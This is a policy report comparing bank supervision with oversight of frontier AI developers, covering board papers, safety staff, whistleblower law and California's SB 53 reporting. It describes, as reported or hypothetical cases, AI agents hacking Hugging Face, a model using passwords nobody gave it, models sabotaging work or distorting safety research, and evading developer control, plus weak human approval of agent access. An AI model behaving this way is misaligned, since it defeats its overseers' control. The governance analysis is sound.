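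The panel concluded that the bank's "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution". The bank was profitable and well capitalised, and its published accounts gave investors little reason to worry. Internal records showed that directors did not challenge managers enough about non-financial risks, such as breaking the law or mistreating customers. Internal auditors had repeatedly criticised the bank's money-laundering controls, but the board's audit committee had not pressed managers hard enough to fix them. The panel also found that the framework for managing operational risk worked better on paper than in practice. APRA responded by adding A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement until it made improvements.

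However, APRA had supervised Commonwealth Bank throughout those years and could have asked for the same papers much earlier. Only a public scandal prompted a thorough reading. The inquiry therefore shows that a determined reader can learn a lot from board papers, but also that a supervisor can have access to them for years and miss the pattern.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, examined internal documents from seven large financial companies and interviewed their directors and executives for its 2019 report *Director and Officer Oversight of Non-Financial Risk*. It found that managers often exceeded their boards' limits on non-financial risk, particularly compliance risk, sometimes for long periods. Important information was often buried in very long packs of board papers. Some directors also knew more than others because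 they had spoken informally with executives.

An Australian company's annual report ordinarily describes its risk committee and how often it met. Readers would learn that the company had limits on compliance risk, but not that its managers were exceeding them and the board was letting them continue. ASIC's work is weaker evidence that access prevents harm, because ASIC didn't test whether the companies it reviewed later behaved better than others.

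### Tarullo's explanation

Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, thinks supervision is usually fairly effective but prone to "periodic, sometimes spectacular, failure", even under leaders who want it to be tough. He doubts that it can catch a dangerous bank that complies with the rules, which he considers its main purpose. Three of the 25 largest US banks failed in quick succession in 2023 while mostly in compliance. This seems to him strong evidence for his doubts, although he accepts that the third, First Republic, might have survived if the other two had not failed.

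His explanation starts with politics. While the economy is growing, few people want banks to lend less. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many with heavy losses on commercial property loans.

Complaints about supervision also come mostly from banks that think their examiners are too strict. These banks can complain to the agency's leaders or to a member of Congress. An examiner who overlooks a bad risk model rarely draws complaints, because the mistake may stay hidden until a recession years later.

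Tarullo is more concerned about supervisors' career incentives inside their agencies than about the familiar theory that they go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Leaders who want rigorous supervision draw up lists of priorities, which turn into checklists. Examiners who work through the list are safe from criticism. If they spend a month on an unlisted worry, they may neglect something on the list and then lose the argument about the worry. Tarullo has asked many supervisors about this, and they generally answered that their bank would probably not fail, but displeasing their superiors would have immediate consequences.

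Checklists can also make supervisors too strict about small things, because a minor finding proves that the examiner looked. The same system can therefore burden banks with trivial demands and miss the problems that cause them to fail. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings seem to fit this pattern. Federal Reserve records show that 13 concerned technology, data or cybersecurity and only one directly concerned the modelling of interest rate risk.

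### The American shift away from process

Since 2025 the US agencies have concluded from this kind of record that supervisors should spend less time on governance and paperwork and more on financial risk. The narrower tests for formal findings that took effect in November 2026 are part of this change. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the reasoning in a June 2025 speech. About two-thirds of the largest banking groups had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although the great majority met expectations for capital and liquidity. She took the mismatch as a sign that supervisors were giving too much weight to processes and documentation.

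Tarullo describes several changes that followed. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. The next month it changed its ratings so that a large banking group can count as "well managed" despite a deficient rating for governance and controls, provided its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. In April 2026 it began requiring special approval for examinations that compare one practice across several banks.

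Tarullo agrees with the agencies that supervisors have sometimes lost sight of a bank's finances while studying its procedures, and that they have pushed banks towards a standard "best practice" without good reason. But he calls the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". Capital rules depend on banks' own estimates of their risks, and if the processes behind those estimates are poor, a bank can appear to have enough capital when it doesn't. Outsiders also can't tell which processes examiners have stopped checking. If examiners no longer check risk models, the agencies have in effect deregulated banks without having to announce or defend the change.

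Silicon Valley Bank's failure is evidence for both sides of this argument. As Bowman's argument would suggest, its supervisors concentrated on how it managed liquidity while its actual liquidity deteriorated. But the findings about its board, risk management and internal audit were among the clearest warnings it received, and they came nine months before the collapse. In August 2022 the bank was rated deficient for governance but satisfactory for capital and liquidity, so it would have counted as well managed under the new system.

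### Seeing a problem and acting on it

More access would have helped at JPMorgan, where the supervisor didn't have some of the reports it needed. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had most of the important facts. But before they could penalise the bank, someone had to recognise that a broken limit was dangerous and persuade colleagues who had recently approved the bank's rating, and officials in Washington had to agree. None of these steps had a deadline, and at each one it was easier to wait for the next examination than to act.

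Some of these obstacles would be fairly easy to reduce. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended a clearer process for deciding when to escalate a concern. Tarullo thinks such a process should set deadlines and name the officials responsible, so that a later investigator could see who had decided to wait. He doubts this would be enough, because examiners would still have reasons not to raise an unwelcome concern. More ambitiously, he suggests that agencies use AI to search all their confidential information for problems, partly because an AI system has no career to protect. Human supervisors would investigate what it found and record their decisions, but their superiors could still decide to do nothing.

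Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors eventually decided to act, but they spent more than seven months preparing the enforcement agreement, which covered the board, risk management, liquidity and internal audit. The Federal Reserve's review cites a draft dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

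## What would an AI company's board papers show a regulator?

Bank examiners know which board to ask for minutes and which papers it should have received. An official examining a frontier AI developer would first have to find out which directors deal with safety, and at some companies that is hard to tell from outside.

### How safety matters reach the directors

OpenAI has the most fully described arrangement. A nonprofit controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Each has its own board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the nonprofit's board includes a Safety and Security Committee that can "oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its executives would brief this committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.

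A power over releases may not cover internal deployment. If OpenAI's engineers begin using a model months before customers do, the company has not yet released a product, so the committee would have to rely on its more general power to oversee and review.

The public also learns little about what the committee decides. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But outsiders can't distinguish a committee that objects in private and gets its way from one that never objects. The committee's minutes and papers could show a regulator whether it has objected and whether OpenAI gave way.

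Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a growing share of its directors, rising to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to deploy a new model. Before deploying the model, they had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report on the model's capabilities, and the feedback from inside and outside the company. If Anthropic followed that policy, its directors have received the sort of papers an examiner would want.

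Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are listed companies, so they publish the charters of their board committees. In 2025 Alphabet's audit and compliance committee and Meta's audit and risk oversight committee had the main responsibility for overseeing risk, along with other matters such as the accounts. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add oversight of AI to its committee's charter. xAI, a private company until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, disclosed much less about its board. Companies don't ordinarily publish minutes, so outsiders can't tell what a committee decided about a particular model, even from a detailed charter.

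### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is two pages long, including a page of signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

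Its text, which carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms of each:

| Layer | What the company commits to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways |
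| Internal team | Give a team the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Board committee | Designate an independent committee of directors to oversee and receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems |

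The accord resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. Unlike that model, it requires only the external auditor and the board committee to be independent. A company could meet the terms with an internal team that reports to the executive who runs the controls, which would be unacceptable for an internal auditor at a bank.

The board committee is the most useful part for a future regulator because it is supposed to receive reports from everyone else. Its papers would show what the engineers, the internal team and the outside auditor each thought of the same controls. The first layer includes training as well as deployment, so the papers should also cover models the public has never used.

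However, none of the four layers requires a company to show anything to the government. The signatories say the arrangement will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go only to the company's own directors. The accord is also voluntary. The signatories accept that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promise to carry them out whether or not that happens.

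The White House announced no way of enforcing these promises, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

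Trump also justified leaving the work to the companies by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a fair point about testing a model, but a weaker argument against reading board papers, which are written for directors who mostly aren't engineers.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. SpaceX took part in place of xAI. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

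The commitment about boards is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee could therefore hold its first meeting on time with no audit findings to discuss.

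The task force does want to hear about accidents. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and other problems. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Under these plans the government would learn that a model had broken into another company's computers, but it might never learn whether the developer's directors had been warned beforehand.

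### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

State officials have come closer to an AI company's board through charity law. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. That October, both agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

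Some of the conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) concern board membership. From October 2026, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, must stay off the company's board. The aim is presumably to have someone in charge of safety who is independent of the business.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest, when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned to keep the nonprofit in control, calls this "a critical foundational requirement".

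Board papers would be the natural way to check whether directors obey that rule. If a paper asking them to approve a model's safeguards included a forecast of the revenue lost to a delay, an examiner would have good reason to ask why. Without the papers, the examiner would have to take the directors' word for what they considered.

The attorneys general obtained some rights to notice and information, but the right to observe the company's board went to someone inside OpenAI:

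| Right | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | Delaware's attorney general |
| 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine the officials' monitoring | The attorneys general |
| Meetings twice a year with the nonprofit's board | The attorneys general |
| Meetings four times a year with senior staff | The attorneys general |
| Attending the company's board meetings as an observer and receiving the board's information | The chair of the Safety and Security Committee |

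The notice provisions cover changes to the company's structure. OpenAI would have to tell officials if it planned to abolish the safety committee, but not if the committee had just approved a model over staff objections. The meetings are more promising, since officials can ask directors about any model they have heard of. But without having read the board papers, as a bank examiner would have, an attorney general would find it much harder to know what to ask or whether the answer was complete.

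California's attorney general can also demand papers when investigating whether a charity is keeping to its purposes, but officials tend to use that power once they suspect something. This route also depends on OpenAI's unusual history. No charity controls Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX, so the same officials couldn't use it to get similar terms from them.

### A board pack for a new internal model

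Suppose a developer wants 600 of its engineers to use a new model that can write code and run it on the company's servers. The board's safety committee meets on 14 May to approve this. Three days earlier the directors receive a 180-page pack. Its agenda allows 15 minutes for the model. The pack also contains a three-page proposal from the head of research, one slide from the safety team, a draft resolution, and a list of unfinished actions from earlier meetings.

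An examiner obtains the pack and also the records that staff used to prepare it. The differences are as follows:

| What the directors received | What the underlying records contain |
|---|---|
| Safety testing is complete | Staff finished four of the six planned tests. The other two were to measure whether the model would sabotage its users' work |
| There were no critical incidents | The log has 11 cases in which the model used a password nobody had given it. Staff graded each one "moderate" |
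| The company monitors internal use | Software checks the engineers' own sessions, but not the automated jobs that run overnight |
| The safety team supports approval | Two of the seven reviewers objected in the decision memo |
| Internal use will start on 20 May | Forty engineers have been using the model since 2 May |

The board pack shows what the company told its directors and how long they had to read it, but by itself it can't show that anyone misled them. A summary has to leave things out, and "moderate" may have been a reasonable grade for the passwords. The examiner would want to know who chose the grade and whether the company's definition of a critical incident covers a model that gets round its restrictions.

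The statement that testing was complete is more serious because it was false. The head of research may have written the proposal in April, expecting the last two tests to be done by May. If an earlier draft of the safety team's slide listed the unfinished tests and the final version didn't, the examiner can ask who removed them.

The memo clearly records the two reviewers' dissent and gives their reasons. They thought the company shouldn't give the model overnight access to its servers until monitoring covered those hours. The directors never learned of the disagreement, so they couldn't have asked about it. If a director had heard about it informally and voted against the proposal, the minutes should record the vote, though perhaps not the reason.

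In this case the minutes read, "The Committee discussed the proposal and approved it, subject to an update within 60 days." The examiner therefore looks for an update by mid-July, but the committee's July papers contain none. In September the action list marks the item as closed, and the only related paper is an email in which the head of research told the committee's secretary that everything was going well. The directors had let the head of research, whom they were supervising, decide that he had met their condition.

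The start date could matter most. If 40 engineers were already using the model, the committee was approving something that had happened without its permission. The company may have a sensible rule that allows small trials, but then the proposal should have mentioned the trial. If it has no such rule, the examiner has found that the committee's approval doesn't control internal deployment, however carefully the directors read their papers.

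From this, the examiner would know which tests to ask for, which two employees to interview first, and how much to trust the company's next assurance that testing is complete. The examiner still wouldn't know whether the model is dangerous, and it might do its nightly work perfectly well.

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The newspaper had seen company emails. According to Duball's account of its report, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. Emails like these can show that employees were worried, but an official would also need the Safety and Security Committee's papers to find out whether those concerns reached the committee.

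### Would the minutes become blander?

Companies could respond to supervision by writing less down. Lawyers already keep minutes short for fear of lawsuits, and a regulator reading those minutes would give lawyers another reason to take out anything revealing. Managers might also move difficult conversations to phone calls, or show directors slides that nobody keeps.

Giving regulators access to board papers could do damage by making the papers less candid, because directors need that candor more than regulators do. A safety team that would have written "we don't know whether this model is trying to deceive us" might choose something vaguer. It's hard to say how often this would happen, since nobody can compare the papers a company wrote with the ones it would have written if regulators couldn't see them.

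But the objection is strongest when a regulator reads only the minutes. The examiner in the example learned far more from comparing the board pack with the underlying records than from the single sentence in the minutes. The company can't easily make those records bland, because engineers need an accurate incident log to fix the model, and access logs record who used it and when. A company that removed bad news only from the board's papers would make the gap between those papers and the records more obvious.

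American courts already draw inferences from omissions in this way. In 2015 three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, and a shareholder sued the company's directors. He had obtained the board's minutes, which showed no regular discussion of food safety. Managers had received reports of contamination before the deaths, but the minutes had no record of them telling the board. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because of what the minutes lacked. The court ruled only that the shareholder had alleged enough to proceed, not that the directors were liable.

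The decision gives directors of Delaware companies a reason to keep fuller minutes about safety. If the board's records don't mention safety, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. Lawyers who advise a board to write less to avoid one kind of lawsuit may therefore expose it to another.

OpenAI may have made an omission of this kind. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in 2024 that the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT and had learned of it on Twitter. An examiner could have checked this by comparing the board papers from late 2022 with the release date, even if the minutes were not candid.

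An omission can still have an innocent explanation, as it can at a bank, so the examiner has to ask about it before drawing a conclusion. Companies would also need to keep everything they show directors, as US examiners expect banks to do. Otherwise, examiners would have no reliable record to compare.

If examiners treated every omission as concealment, managers could protect themselves by sending directors everything, and a pack of 180 pages might grow to 2,000. Australian regulators found important warnings buried in packs like that at large financial companies. The board papers would then mention the two dissenting reviewers, but the directors would be no more likely to know about them.

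## Could a regulator question an AI company's risk and safety staff?

An examiner who read in a decision memo that two reviewers had dissented would want to talk to them. At a bank this would be simple, because examiners can question staff at any level and usually know whom to ask. At AI companies, people with quite different titles do similar work, and AI regulators generally can't interview them without first opening an investigation.

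### Who does the work of a chief risk officer?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) assigns much of this work to a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) relies on a Safety Advisory Group, and the company also has a head of safety, Saachi Jain. Google DeepMind uses review councils. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) named an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council among the bodies that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability.

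| Company | Closest to a chief risk officer | Who is above them | Route to the directors | Closest to internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the policy's governance section | Sends the board each risk report and decision, jointly with the chief executive | Regular internal reviews, plus an outside review about once a year |
| OpenAI | Head of safety and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee, in the group's case | Through executives, though a board committee can demand reports | Legal and compliance reviews |
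| Google DeepMind | Review councils led by executives | Google DeepMind's management | None described in the framework | Alphabet's internal auditors, who answer to a board committee |

Anthropic's officer and chief executive decide together whether a model can go ahead, as they did under the 2024 policy, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' AI already poses, the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

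But the same officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. This is a bit like putting a bank's head of lending in charge of credit risk. The policy partly makes up for this by letting staff take complaints to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. Complaints about the officer must reach at least one director. However, the policy's governance section doesn't require the board to approve the officer's removal, a safeguard the Basel Committee recommends for a bank's chief risk officer.

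OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on each model and can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from those executives, and the board can reverse their decisions. But the framework gives the group's chair no separate way to take a disagreement to the board.

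The directors would probably understand such a disagreement if they heard about it. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, previously worked at the US government's AI institute, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, so the rules may change.

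OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who assess these risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. One reasonable argument for putting risk specialists next to engineers is that the engineers might otherwise ignore them. In the three lines model, though, this moves part of the second line into the first. A regulator would have to interview each leader, and perhaps only Jain could explain how the risks relate to each other.

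A counterpart to the head of internal audit is harder to find. Anthropic's annual outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, mentions a chief compliance officer but no internal audit function. Alphabet has internal auditors, though Schuett found in 2022 that such teams mostly dealt with business risks.

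The EU's code of practice may push companies closer to the banking model. It calls on them to assign monitoring of the largest risks to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, and it suggests that a head of internal audit could check the work for the board. OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who may not work closely with the people running the tests.

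### What would interviews add to the documents?

Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve every request by an AI agent for access to its main servers. The log shows 900 requests, each with an approver's name. An examiner asks one of the approvers to describe the last request she refused. She can't remember refusing any, because requests arrive in batches late in the day and her team approves them together. A colleague adds that he usually lets another AI model read the requests first.

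The control exists and nobody lied about it, but it doesn't do what the company's risk report assumes. Nobody wrote this down because it seemed normal. Apollo Research says many AI risks depend partly on a company's norms, as well as its procedures and controls. Norms are particularly hard to find in documents.

Interviews can also uncover dissent that nobody wrote down. A tester might have thought a test was too easy but kept quiet because her manager had already promised a release date. She may say more if an examiner asks what she would have done with another month. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so an examiner there could question many people. If several of them independently named the same conclusion as the weakest, the examiner would know to examine that conclusion next.

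Staff can misremember, hold grudges or repeat what a lawyer told them to say, so an examiner has to check their answers against the records, as bank examiners do. In the example, the times in the approval log would show whether the engineers approved requests in batches.

Staff turnover at AI companies is a problem for regulators who want to question safety staff. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, and that Dylan Scandinaro ran preparedness for about five months before moving to other work. An examiner who visited once a year could miss a safety leader's entire time in the job. The Basel Committee advises bank supervisors to consider meeting a departing head of internal audit, and this would make even more sense for departing safety leaders at AI companies.

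### What can staff tell an authority?

California has the most specific law, *SB 53*, in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee with a contract under California law is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

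It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* defines a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An engineer whose job is to monitor models for such behaviour would probably be covered, but a network engineer who noticed it while repairing a server might not be. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts also covered contractors.

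Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and send anyone who uses it a monthly update. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must share these disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee accuses. A regulator with access to board papers could use these reports to see which warnings reached the directors, without needing to know who gave them.

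An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a court to stop it. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

Whistleblowers have much less protection when they go to a private organisation. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo (2026), *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reserved judgment on the firings.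 In his view, California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but doesn't protect disclosures to private third parties or the press, and probably shouldn't (Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

This limit is reasonable because a company can't keep its security secrets if any employee can legally pass them to an outside group. But embedded evaluators are also private organisations, so employees who confide in one may have to rely on the company's own rules, such as the protocol for employee discussions in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

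The firings may also discourage people from using the protected channels. The researchers argue that their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). An employee who isn't sure what the law covers may well say nothing.

The EU protects a wider group of people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when an authority has failed to act on their report. The AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. A whistleblower must report a suspected breach, not just a danger that breaks no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious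 risks, so ignoring one could itself be a breach. A bigger limitation is that many of the relevant staff work in the United States, where they would have trouble enforcing European employment rights.

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to federal officials, to Congress or within the company. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. New York's general whistleblower law already covers anyone who reasonably believes their employer's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not they work on risk.

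### Volunteers, witnesses and routine contacts

A whistleblower law helps officials only when somebody decides to come forward. That person usually thinks the problem is serious enough to risk a career over, so the information may be very valuable. But officials can't infer from silence that nothing is wrong. An official who can summon staff doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. However, officials tend to use this power once they suspect something, and by then the witnesses have lawyers and good reasons to answer narrowly.

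Routine meetings work differently because nobody has to accuse anyone. An examiner who interviews 30 people every year can compare their answers with one another and with last year's. The meetings also give some cover to an employee with a serious concern, since colleagues can't tell which of the 30 raised it. Bank supervisors can use all three approaches, but AI officials have fewer options:

| Jurisdiction | Can staff come forward with legal protection? | Can officials summon staff? | Do staff meet officials routinely? |
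|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, under SB 53 and general law | Yes, in an investigation | Only at OpenAI, under its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general |
| New York | Yes, under general law | Yes, in an investigation | No legal requirement |
| US federal government | No law specific to AI | Yes, in an investigation by a body such as the Federal Trade Commission | No legal requirement |
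| European Union | Yes, about breaches of the AI Act | The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models include no express power to compel interviews | No legal requirement |

American officials have begun to use their investigative powers. Nolan reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact when METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days investigating that hack. Officials who interviewed him now would be questioning a former employee in a dispute with the company. If they had met staff routinely, they might have heard his account while he still worked there.

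### Would a risk officer gain influence?

A risk officer who meets the regulator regularly might become harder to ignore. Managers would know that if they overruled the officer without a good reason, the regulator could ask about it at the next meeting. But they might also start to treat the officer as an informant and stop sharing bad news.

Research on banks provides some evidence that risk officers' standing matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. Groups with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone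 else.

These results don't prove that powerful risk officers made the banks safer, because a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans. They also don't measure contact with supervisors, and Hirtle and colleagues did not test their idea that supervision gives risk managers more influence.

Paul Moore, however, was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, and he told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job for warning the bank that it was growing too fast. HBOS denied this, and an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, supported the bank. Whoever was right, Moore had little job security even though his work included making sure the bank followed its supervisor's rules.

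A regulator could reduce this danger by interviewing many people besides the risk officer and by requiring the company to explain any dismissal. It could also ask the officer which decisions they heard about only afterwards. Anthropic would have trouble excluding its Responsible Scaling Officer from major decisions without breaking its own policy, which requires the officer's approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is easier to bypass because the chief executive can already decide without it. An examiner could ask the group's chair how often that has happened.

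## What must developers report under California, New York and Illinois law?

Officials who can't routinely read a developer's papers or question its staff rely on what the company sends them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to report serious incidents and submit confidential summaries of their own risk assessments of models they use internally. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

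### Which companies and which risks?

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must also publish a safety framework and send summaries about internal use.

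The computing threshold may become outdated. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but need less computing power, while still covering older, inefficient ones. California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

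- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity. It also fits some dangers of internal deployment poorly because it concerns single incidents. A model that slightly distorted its developer's safety research every day for a year could do a lot of damage without any single event meeting the definition. A company might reasonably conclude that it did not have to report an assessment of that danger.

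### What does California's quarterly summary have to contain?

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, reproduces this wording, which gives companies a lot of discretion.

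SB 53 doesn't set a length or a list of contents for a summary. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose about managing catastrophic risk. A company could probably leave out its test results, the tests it had not finished, and which staff disagreed and why. SB 53 does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

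The ban on misleading statements gives a cautious lawyer a reason to shorten a developer's summary of its risk assessment. Suppose the developer with 600 engineers in the earlier example had to summarise its assessment of the new coding model. A statement that testing was complete would be false, because staff had finished only four of the six tests. A statement that the developer monitored internal use might be misleading, because the monitoring didn't cover overnight jobs. But if the developer wrote only that it had assessed one new model for internal use and judged the potential for catastrophic risk to be low, the attorney general would have trouble showing that this was false, even though two reviewers had objected.

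The provision that sets up the reporting channel refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", which suggests that "any assessment" includes those that found little risk. The reporting duty doesn't itself require a company to carry out an assessment. That requirement comes indirectly from the company's published framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that the framework must cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The company must then follow its framework.

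SB 53 doesn't define internal use, and it lets the company decide how often to assess its models and when a set of test results becomes an assessment. An engineer's log of a model misusing passwords is probably not an assessment of catastrophic risk, and neither is an early draft that a manager sends back for more work. If the final version is milder than the draft, the state receives a summary of the final version.

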